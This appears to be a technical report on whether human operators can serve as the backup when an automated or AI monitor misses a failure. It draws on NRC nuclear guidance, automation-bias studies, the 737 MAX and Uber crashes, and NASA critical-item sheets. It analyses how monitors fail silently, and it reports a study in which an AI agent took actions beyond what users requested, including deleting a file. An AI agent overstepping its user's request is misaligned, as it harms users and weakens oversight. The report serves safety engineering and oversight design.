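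The staffing criterion covers events that give one person two jobs at once. An operator who has to open a valve during a fire cannot also fight it. With AI, the conflict may come from one fault affecting many sites. If a supplier's faulty update makes ten water plants overdose on the same night, a remote supervisor who could have handled any one of them will be too late for most. The company should work out how many interventions a single cause could require at once, and staff for that number.

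The NRC advises plants not to count on operators having time to find and study a procedure they seldom use. It also advises plants to look for informal rules and biases among their staff, such as beliefs about when water near electrical equipment is dangerous, and to correct them in procedures and training. Staff at an AI-controlled plant might believe that the controller is usually right when its commands look odd. That belief could delay their response even if the written procedure is perfect.

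### A cue that does not come from the monitor

A monitor raises no alarm for a danger it misses, so an operator who waits for the alarm will not act in time to prevent the harm. The operator needs a cue from another source.

The NRC wants enough redundancy or variety among a plant's instruments for operators to recognise a false reading. One of its examples is a faulty pressure signal in a reactor. The plant also uses this signal to calculate how far the cooling water is below its boiling point, so one fault corrupts both displays. The two readings may look normal because they agree. A dashboard for an AI system could have the same weakness if it displayed a verdict, a risk score and a written summary that all came from the monitor.

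If the owner of the water plant adds a separate gauge with its own alarm to detect an overdose and call the operator, that alarm is a second automated monitor. It may well be worth installing, but the owner would have to measure how often it misses an overdose and find out what it shares with the first monitor. An owner who claims that a second monitor is impracticable cannot also rely on an automatic alarm to alert the human backup.

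If there is no second alarm, someone has to check the equipment. The NRC considers a case in which a valve closes by itself and the only sign is that a different indicator light comes on. Operators are likely to miss this, so the NRC suggests having someone watch the equipment or adding a warning to the procedure to check it frequently. At the water plant, the operator could read a separate gauge on a fixed schedule. The gauge needs its own sensor, because the monitor may have missed the problem due to a faulty chlorine sensor.

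What counts as an independent cue depends on the AI system. For a software agent that makes payments, the bank's transaction record is independent, but the agent's own summary of its work is not. The cue must also arrive early enough for the human to act. Customer complaints about the taste of chlorine would be independent of the monitor, but would come only after the water had left the tank.

### Demonstrating the action

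The NRC advises plants not to rely on a manual action until at least one crew has demonstrated it. The plant picks an established crew at random, not just from those with the most recent training, and uses the minimum staffing for the shift. Nobody gathers the tools beforehand or loosens a valve that is usually stiff. Anyone who would normally be at the far end of the site starts from there. The demonstration runs from the first sign of fire to the confirmation that the action worked, and somebody times each stage.

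If the crew takes too long, the plant can choose a different route, move equipment closer or divide the work among more people, and then try again. If no arrangement works, the plant needs another form of protection, such as fire barriers.

After crews first demonstrate that they can perform a simple action, regular training may be enough to maintain that ability. The NRC expects them to repeat the demonstration for complex actions, such as those that involve coordinating several people, interpreting many alarms or assessing an ambiguous situation. Operators responding to an AI controller will often face ambiguity, because an unusual command could be a mistake or a sensible reaction to something they have not noticed.

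At the water plant, a tester could, without warning the operator, make the separate gauge show an overdose while the monitor continues to report normal operation. The operator would carry out every step except shutting off the pump, since that would stop disinfection. The plant would have to test the pump switch separately, such as during maintenance. Nuclear plants have the same difficulty with valves that staff cannot safely move while the reactor is running. The NRC prefers to time those steps when the equipment is out of service.

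A few successful drills show that an action is feasible, but are weak evidence of how often it would fail. If five crews each succeed once, the calculation used for the monitor's test cases supports only a failure rate below 45% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 10% takes 29 drills without a failure, or about six for each crew. At a 10% failure rate, the plant's one unprotected event a century would lead to one overdose in a thousand years, provided that whatever defeats the monitor does not also mislead the operator. Crews may also perform better when they expect a drill than on an ordinary night.

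### How much extra time to require

A drill cannot recreate everything that slows people down in an emergency. The NRC lists locked doors, faulty radios, smoke, hoses in the way and too many people in the same space. People also differ in strength, memory and how they react to pressure. Plants therefore have to show that they have more time than the drill took.

In 2004, while drafting a rule on manual actions, the NRC asked a panel of six experts how much extra time to require, after a search had found no directly usable data. The panel included experienced inspectors, a former senior reactor operator, a human-factors specialist and a consultant on fire risk.

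The experts began with a hypothetical fire that could open a reactor's relief valves and let cooling water escape. In a drill, the crew took 5 minutes to detect and locate the fire, and another 4 to send someone to pull fuses so that the valves would stay shut. The crew had 20 minutes before the problem became serious. Each expert privately estimated how much longer than 9 minutes the job might take in a real fire. The experts then explained their reasoning to each other and estimated again.

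| Expert | Minutes added at first | Minutes added after discussion | Final total, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | 30 | 18 | 27 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 19 |

The first estimates ranged from 1 to 30 extra minutes. After the discussion, most of the experts settled on roughly doubling the original 9 minutes. That gives about 18 minutes, which is within the 20 available, so the action counts as reliable in the NRC's account. However, two of the six experts gave final totals above 20 minutes, so by their estimates a real crew could have been too late.

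The panel then considered a reactive version of the same problem, in which the crew waits until the valves have opened. The experts multiplied a drill time of 4.5 minutes by factors mostly between 2 and 3, though one was 6.6. They had little time for this case and did not revise their answers. For a 24-minute task involving several people and locations, their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. The last case was a harder version in which the fire had already closed some of the valves. Its drill time was 32 minutes, and the totals ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

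The panel recommended a factor of at least 2, meaning the time available should be at least twice the time measured in the drill, partly to leave room for correcting mistakes. The panel assumed that the plant had met all the other criteria, run a realistic drill and calculated the time available from reasonable worst-case conditions. The NRC later dropped the proposed rule. It included the panel's work as an illustration in its 2007 guide but cautioned that a factor of 2 is not always necessary.

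The factor is a considered judgement, not a measurement. The experts discussed aiming for a specific failure rate, such as 1% with 95% confidence, but decided numerical goals were impractical, so nobody can convert a doubled time into a probability of success. The NRC acknowledges that panels seeking consensus can lose minority views or give a dominant member too much influence. The experts' estimates moved much closer together after they talked, which could mean they learned from each other or that some gave way.

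The factor of two applies only to a time that staff have measured. The NRC mentions an extreme case in which people estimated that a complex job, such as starting up and controlling an emergency injection system, would take 30 minutes. A fairly realistic demonstration took nearly 90. Doubling the estimate would have given 60 minutes, almost half an hour too short. A company could make the same mistake by doubling its engineers' estimate of how quickly they could shut down an AI system.

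In its 2016 guidance, the NRC also accepts a margin long enough to recover from any single credible operator mistake. This ties the margin to the task, but it depends on the analyst thinking of the mistake that takes longest to recover from.

### The water plant's timeline

The operator at the water plant reads a separate gauge every 10 minutes. It has its own chlorine sensor and no alarm. In drills on the day shift, the response takes 14 minutes:

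- 2 minutes to notice the high reading and take a second one;
- 3 minutes to open the procedure and decide to act;
- 5 minutes to walk to the pump room;
- 2 minutes to shut off the pump;
- 2 minutes to check that chlorine has stopped flowing.

In the worst case, the overdose starts just after a reading, so the operator does not see it for 10 minutes. The owner then doubles the 14 minutes to allow for whatever the drill left out:

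10 + (2 × 14) = 38 minutes

This is within the 40 minutes available, so the human backup passes, but with only 2 minutes to spare. Small changes are enough to make it fail:

| Case | Longest wait for a reading that shows the overdose | Response time, doubled | Total | Within 40 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift, readings every 10 minutes | 10 | 28 | 38 | Yes |
| Same, but the gauge takes 3 minutes to register a change | 13 | 28 | 41 | No |
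| Day shift, hourly readings | 60 | 28 | 88 | No |
| Night shift, readings every 10 minutes | 10 | 44 | 54 | No |

Hourly readings are too infrequent even if no safety margin is required, because the overdosed water could leave the tank before the operator next looks at the gauge. An operator who takes 14 minutes to respond would stop an overdose in time only if the next reading came within 26 minutes, which happens about 43% of the time if overdoses start at random. A drill that started just before a reading would make hourly readings look adequate.

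The night shift takes 22 minutes to respond because the only operator works at the far end of the site and needs 13 minutes to walk to the pump room. With the 10-minute wait, the response would finish after 32 minutes if it went as well as the drill. It is therefore feasible, but leaves too little spare time to be called reliable. More frequent readings would not help, since the doubled response time alone is 44 minutes. The owner could install a pump switch in the control room, which would remove the walk and reduce the total to 28 minutes with the response time still doubled. A cheaper option is to run the plant on the fixed dose at night.

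A sceptical reviewer might ask why the owner doubled the response time but not the wait, since the expert panel's 9 minutes included the time to detect the fire. Doubling the wait would give 48 minutes, which is too long. The owner can reply that 10 minutes is already the longest possible wait, whereas 14 minutes is what a crew achieved on one occasion. That reply is convincing only if the operator reads the gauge every 10 minutes. An operator who has read a normal value thousands of times may start to skip readings or write down the usual number without looking. One skipped reading would raise the total to 48 minutes.

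The NRC's alternative method gives a similar result. If the slowest credible mistake is overlooking one high reading, recovering from it adds 10 minutes, for a total of 10 + 14 + 10 = 34 minutes. The plant passes only if the operator makes no other mistake and the response is as fast as in the drill.

### Checking the claim in four phases

The NRC's four-phase method is meant to reveal an unworkable action before a plant depends on it.

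Analysts calculate the time available for operators to act from how the plant behaves during the event. They estimate the time required separately, by listing the steps operators take and timing each one. Those steps can rely only on alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event, and the estimate must assume minimum staffing. The NRC warns that expert judgement can bias these estimates.

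The agency reviews an action more closely if it is complex or if the time available exceeds the time required by only a small margin, such as less than 30 minutes. At the water plant, the time required is 24 minutes in the worst case, including the wait for a reading, which leaves a margin of 16 minutes. For a 30-minute margin, the operator would have to notice the overdose and stop the pump within 10 minutes of the overdose starting. Human backups for fast-moving AI systems will nearly always need this closer review.

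**Preliminary validation** is a check of the analysis by people who did not carry it out, including operators, technical experts and human-factors specialists. Their methods can include walking through the steps, building mock-ups of the controls or testing on a partial simulator. These reviewers can help identify assumptions that the original analysts never wrote down. The NRC wants at least two methods when the margin is under 30 minutes. The water plant's owner might have an engineer from another site walk to the pump room with a stopwatch, and separately time operators responding to a mock-up of the gauge. The NRC recommends this phase for complex changes and new designs, because a problem found later may force the plant to redesign equipment that is nearly finished.

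In full validation, all the crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces their own control room. They perform steps outside the control room on the actual equipment or an accurate copy. The crews' average time must be no longer than the estimate from the analysis, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available.

Suppose five crews at the water plant respond in 11, 12, 13, 14 and 20 minutes. Their average of 14 minutes matches the estimate, but the plant still fails because of the slowest crew. For that crew, the 10-minute wait, the 20-minute response and the 14-minute margin add up to 44 minutes.

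The simulator must also reproduce the hardest version of the event. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a case at Salem Unit 2, a US reactor where operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a different source of water after a leak. The plant changed its procedures on the assumption that operators would have 11.3 minutes. In the hardest case, a valve would fail to close automatically and the crew would have to take extra steps. The simulator could not model that failure, so the tests left those steps out. The plant also had not allowed for operator mistakes, and the NRC found that it had not adequately justified the change. For an AI system, the simulator must be able to show dangerous behaviour while the monitor indicates that everything is normal, because crews are needed most when the monitor fails to trip.

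Changes to equipment, procedures or training can unintentionally make an action slower. The NRC wants plants to keep track of whether operators can still perform the action, though it does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Plants also have to protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and explain to their designers which equipment the operators depend on.

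Updating the AI system can also change how much time the operator has. An updated chlorine controller might raise the dose faster than the old one, so that dangerous water reaches the public sooner. The operator would still take 14 minutes to respond but would have less than 40 minutes to do so. The owner should therefore recalculate the time available after every update, even if the operator's response time hasn't changed.

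### When people cannot do it in time

If crews cannot perform an action successfully, the NRC tells the plant to change the design and consider automation. A 1997 NRC information notice quotes earlier guidance that operator action cannot replace automatic protection of a reactor's safety limits, although operators may still act to make the plant safe. It also quotes an industry standard that lets operators perform a safety action only if one mistake in a single manipulation would not push the plant beyond its design requirements.

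The water plant's owner could automate using the flow-based check, which would act without waiting for anyone to read a gauge. The owner could also allow more time by installing a larger tank. If the tank held treated water for 60 minutes instead of 40, the night shift's 54 minutes would be acceptable.

Some AI systems leave no time for a person to respond. If a software agent can permanently delete a company's records within two seconds of deciding to, even a well-trained person can't serve as a backup. The company could delay each deletion by an hour to give someone a chance to cancel it, but that person would still need an independent cue to know that there was something to cancel.

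## How people have performed as the backup

A timed drill at the water plant measures how fast an operator can stop an overdose. It is weaker evidence that the operator will notice a bad reading after years of normal ones, or believe that reading when the monitor shows no problem. Psychologists have studied these problems since the 1940s, first with radar and aircraft, later with cars, and now with people who supervise AI.

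### Watching for a rare event

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment in which people watched a clock hand for two hours and looked for occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

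An operator who reads the water plant's separate gauge every 10 minutes takes 52,560 readings a year. If the monitor misses one overdose a century, only about one reading in 5 million would be the first to show it. A reading of 8 mg/L is much easier to spot than a tool in a cluttered bag, but only if the operator is still reading the gauge carefully.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency, meaning checking an automated system too little, occurred when people had several tasks and the manual ones competed for their attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not prevent it.

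In a well-known experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both cases. A busy operator may therefore check a monitor least when it performs consistently.

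### Accepting a wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the automation gave no warning. For example, an operator might ignore a high gauge reading because the monitor has raised no alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals.

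*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
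|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers invented the suggestions, so these figures do not predict error rates in a hospital. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* supports the direction of the result. It describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI advice.

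Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an AI assistant with 13 physicians in 260 simulated consultations. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% of the time without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it, but this difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

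The 38.8% still matters for a human backup, because a person can make the same mistakes as a monitor without being biased towards it. Those physicians made the assistant's mistake without knowing what it had suggested, presumably because the same cases misled both.

Two experiments from 2026 more closely resemble the job of supervising an AI system. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code. Automatic checks tested the agent's work. In some tasks the code was wrong but passed the checks, so the participant was like an operator whose monitor had missed a problem. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

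Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed visibly, participants readily recognised that something was wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Thirty-four participants had to approve or reject each action, and let through 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40%).

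Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since 30 of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. Without that action the figure is still 32%, which includes approvals to read private messages and permanently delete a file. The participants had no real accounts or money at stake, which may have made them less careful.

In another of Yan's groups, an AI model reviewed the actions beforehand and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions every time, and participants approved 46% of them. A human backup can therefore fail even when the automated check works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

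### Taking back control

Most research on how long people take to regain control comes from automated driving. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. Drivers were slower with a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster if they had already taken over in the same experiment.

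Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from the automation. Drivers can also be holding the wheel before they fully control the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

The water plant's operator has minutes to respond, so these times do not apply directly, but the variation between people still matters. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took more than 13 times as long as the fastest, and a company that plans for the average will have some staff who respond too late. Nearly all of these experiments also began with a signal telling the driver to take over, which an operator does not get when a monitor misses a problem.

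### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make it handle like earlier 737s. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly read high, MCAS could push the nose down, pause for five seconds after the pilots corrected it, and push again.

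Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS, an assumption the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", one category below "hazardous", because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that such a failure causes.

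A U.S. House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew faced the problem on a passenger flight from Bali to Jakarta. A replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. Even with an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew took more than three minutes to find that switching off the electric stabilizer trim solved the problem. They landed safely, but their entry in the maintenance log left out some of what had happened.

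The same airplane took off the next morning as Flight 610 with a different crew. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections. The airplane crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after its left angle-of-attack sensor failed. Boeing had already told airlines about the switches that cut electric power to the trim, and the crew used them. But the airplane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS, the automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down again.

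| Assumption in certification | What the crews faced |
|---|---|
| The problem would be easy to recognise | A stall warning shook the control column from take-off, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed on speed and altitude |
| Pilots would trim away the force on the controls at once | Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column but did not trim consistently |
| An existing procedure would deal with it | Lion Air's pilots had no information about MCAS, and Flight 302's crew could not complete the procedure by hand |
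| Pilots would respond within seconds | The crew that landed safely took more than three minutes |

Indonesia's investigators concluded that mistaken assumptions about pilots had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. Boeing had justified leaving out redundancy by counting on pilots as the backup, but had not tested them under the failure they were supposed to handle.

Some of the responsibility remains in dispute. The NTSB objected that Ethiopia's final report did not adequately cover the crew's performance, including the high engine power that made the trim wheel harder to turn. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), attributes the crashes partly to overreliance on automation. That description fits Flight 610 poorly, because its captain spent several minutes counteracting the automation.

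### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and one safety operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
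|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It switches between several classifications, discarding her earlier movements each time, so it does not predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 | It calculates that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second delay, which Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
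| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, but drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to respond, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

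The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one in late 2017. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB criticised Uber for having no adequate way to deal with complacency, which decades of research had shown to be predictable.

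Uber had also switched off the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. It relied on a person as the backup instead. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

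### The usual credit for an operator

Safety analysts at chemical plants and refineries commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. They use this figure in layer of protection analysis, a method that the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, set out in a 2001 book. Analysts take the frequency at which something goes wrong and multiply it by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. An operator with a failure probability of 0.1 therefore cuts the estimated frequency of harm by a factor of ten.

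This credit has conditions:

- The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, or on another safeguard that the analysis already counts.
- The operator needs a clear indication, a simple written response and regular training.
- There must be enough time. CCPS's examples use 10 minutes for a simple action with clear indications and 40 minutes for a response to an alarm from the ordinary control system.
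- The operator must be able to pick out the alarm. EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, considers an average of less than one alarm every 10 minutes manageable.

EEMUA also advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator action, however simple.

Critics object that 0.1 is a convention rather than a measurement, and that analysts often use it without checking the conditions. The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 shows how operators can be left without a warning. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling, and the operators' level alarms took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. A separate shut-off switch was also not working, and petrol overflowed for more than 20 minutes before it exploded. The UK's Health and Safety Executive later reviewed companies' analyses of similar tanks and found that estimates of human error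 often had a large effect on the result but little justification.

At the water plant, the monitor leaves 0.01 unprotected events a year. If the operator meets all the conditions, the usual credit gives:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 overdoses a year

An operator who has a cue other than the monitor reduces the chance of at least one overdose reaching the public in twenty years from about 18% to 2%. If the monitor is the operator's only cue, the operator's failure probability is 1 and the annual probability of an overdose reaching the public remains 0.01.

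Other assumptions give results in between:

| Operator's situation | Chance that the operator fails | Overdoses reaching the public per year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cue, with all conditions met | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| Same, but one monitor miss in ten has a cause that also misleads the operator | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 530 years |
| Independent cue, but the operator does only as well as Dissanayake's participants with silent defects | 0.61 | 0.006 | 165 years |
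| No cue except the monitor | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |

The 0.61 is only an illustration, because finding a fault in code is harder than reading a gauge. The 0.19 is more realistic. If one miss in ten has a shared cause, the risk nearly doubles, so the owner gains more from finding such causes than from arguing about whether the operator's figure should be 0.1 or 0.08.

The water plant also has no independent alarm, only a gauge that somebody has to read. The owner can justify 0.1 only by showing that operators take these readings reliably.

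### When people have been dependable

In *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) argue from research on vigilance that people watch automation least well when it is highly reliable, and that training, interface design and better AI cannot fix this. They want designers to reserve certain steps for people instead of relying on people to notice errors. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. However, there is evidence that the problem can be reduced.

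One method is to give people part of the work back, since they become less complacent if the automation returns control to them from time to time. The evidence for this effect was already strong when *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* set out to explain it with a computer model. At the water plant, operators could set the chlorine dose by hand for part of each week, with the monitor still running.

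Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reach a similar conclusion from theory. They distinguish people who can only let a system continue or halt it from people who contribute to its work. They suggest that people in the first role may be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to intervene. The water plant's operator has that role, and Uber's operator had it for most of each trip.

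Training can help if it shows people the automation failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, because training can still be useful if it only reduces the bias.

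Wolfe and colleagues later found (2007) that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. Airport security uses a related method, in which X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags.

Dissanayake's participants also improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had scored. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure seems to have had only a brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

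Better displays may help too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found AI agents' errors faster with a redesigned interface. But an earlier design, a flowchart of the agent's process, had produced the lowest error-finding rate of the three the researchers tried, so a more detailed display is not necessarily better.

The time available to respond makes a large difference in aviation. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when faulty angle-of-attack data made its computers push the nose down twice. The computers stopped pushing within seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the captain responded promptly and that the airplane lost 650 feet the first time and 400 the second. The crew landed safely, although the sudden movements injured more than 100 people. Flight 610's crew had a similar sensor fault at about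 5,000 feet, with a system that kept reactivating.

Nuclear engineers account for time when they estimate how likely operators are to fail. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), written for the NRC, gives a nominal probability of 0.1 that a control-room crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event after 10 minutes, and 0.001 after 30. These figures are largely expert judgement, and they assume the crew has received a clear signal. At Buncefield, extra time would not have helped an operator watching the gauge, because it was stuck.

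### What separates good backups from bad ones

No experiment has varied all of these conditions together, but the cases and studies differ in fairly consistent ways.

| Condition | Where people did poorly | Where people did better |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Silent defects in code; Buncefield's stuck gauge | Visible failures in code; the Qantas airplane's sudden movement |
| Time | The alert in Tempe; the low altitude of Flight 610 | The Qantas flight at cruising height |
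| Role | Passive watching, or watching alongside competing tasks | Watching as the only task, or regular turns at manual control |
| Experience of failures | Lion Air's pilots, who did not know about MCAS | Trainees who had seen the automation fail; searchers who practised with frequent targets |
| Checks on the backup | Uber's unreviewed recordings | Programmers who saw their results between rounds |

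An independent cue comes first because the other conditions are of little use without it, but it is not sufficient. In two of Yan's groups, participants received a prompt for every unrequested action and still approved many of these actions. People also need a reason to believe that a prompt might matter, and they lose it if every earlier prompt was for a harmless action.

The water plant's owner could supply that experience by making the separate gauge show a false overdose at an unpredictable time each week. About one reading in 1,000 would then need a response, instead of one in 5 million. If operators caught 29 false overdoses in a row, which would take about seven months, the owner could claim with 95% confidence that they overlook fewer than 10% of such readings. The owner would still have to test the walk to the pump room separately. To keep operators from mistaking a real overdose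 for a test, the owner would also have to require them to respond fully until someone confirms which it is.

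## Writing the case for keeping a single monitor

The water plant's owner can now produce a miss rate, a response time and a record of what operators notice. Whoever decides whether the plant may rely on one monitor needs a single document that contains all of this and explains why there is no second check. NASA's retention rationale serves this purpose for each critical failure. A 1988 review of Shuttle risk management, published by National Academies Press, describes the rationale as the main input to NASA's waiver decisions, so an engineer who leaves a weakness out of it may be hiding that weakness from the people who have to accept the risk.

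### What goes on NASA's sheet

For Shuttle ground equipment, NASA had the analyst begin with the item, its function, its criticality category, the failure mode, the possible causes and the effect. The analyst then gave five kinds of evidence:

1. Design: features or margins that make the failure less likely or remove its causes.
2. Test: tests that would detect the failure or its causes. If staff repeat a test between missions, the sheet gives its frequency and the number of the procedure.
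3. Inspection: ways to find out before or after use whether the failure has occurred. Taking the item apart does not count.
4. Failure history: earlier failures of the same kind, and what engineers did about them.
5. Operational use: the corrective action that would prevent the failure or limit its effect, and the time that action takes.

A human backup belongs under "operational use," where NASA includes flight rules, emergency stops and special crew training for flight hardware. Asking for the operator's response time makes it harder for the writer to say only that "the operator will respond."

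The sheet also creates work for other people. At Kennedy Space Center, the sheets for critical crane gears listed the tests and inspections staff had to carry out, which were followed up through a tracking system. They loaded each crane to its rated limit at intervals and examined the gear oil for signs of wear.

### A Shuttle sheet for a gas detector

The Shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen, which can burn or explode if it leaks. During fuelling and the countdown, a detection system drew gas samples from inside the orbiter. *Critical Items List (CIL) Sheet* (2001), which survives in a private online archive, covers the quick-disconnect fittings in the sample lines.

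| Entry | What the analysts wrote, shortened | What the entry does |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Three quick-disconnect fittings | Identifies the exact parts |
| Function | Connect the sample lines to the gas detection system | Shows what would be lost |
| Criticality | 1S | Marks the fittings as part of a hazard monitor |
| Failure mode | Leak or disconnection during fuelling, countdown or draining | Ties the failure to the times when hydrogen is present |
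| Cause | Mechanical or seal failure | Tells testers and inspectors what to look for |
| Effect | No detection of hydrogen leaks in those areas; possible fire or explosion | Gives the worst result |
| Design | Burst pressure of 3,000 psi, against a design operating pressure of 100 psi | Shows the margin |
| Test | Pressure, leakage, vibration, shock and temperature tests | Shows that the fittings meet the design |
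| Inspection | Checks during manufacture; new seals after each launch preparation | Deals with the seal failures listed under "cause" |
| Failure history | No failures of this kind in two databases | Shows whether the failure has happened before |
| Operational use | Staff calibrate the sensors before each use and monitor the sample flow | Explains how people would notice a failure |
| Corrective action | None | Tells managers that they cannot count on a human backup |
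| Timeframe | About 18 seconds in which nobody could detect a leak | Limits the period of danger |

The most useful entry is "None", meaning that there is no corrective action. The argument therefore depends on the quality of the fittings and on how unlikely the accident is. As the analysts point out, harm would require a failed fitting, a hydrogen leak and an ignition source near the leak, all within those 18 seconds.

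The sheet also has weaknesses. Under NASA's guide, it should give the time the corrective action takes, but the 18 seconds are the time the detector is blind. The analysts do not explain what ends this period, though presumably staff notice the change in sample flow. A revised edition of the sheet still lists one inspection requirement as "TBD" (to be determined). The failure history omits the number of uses, so a reader cannot tell whether the fittings were used ten times or ten thousand times without a failure.

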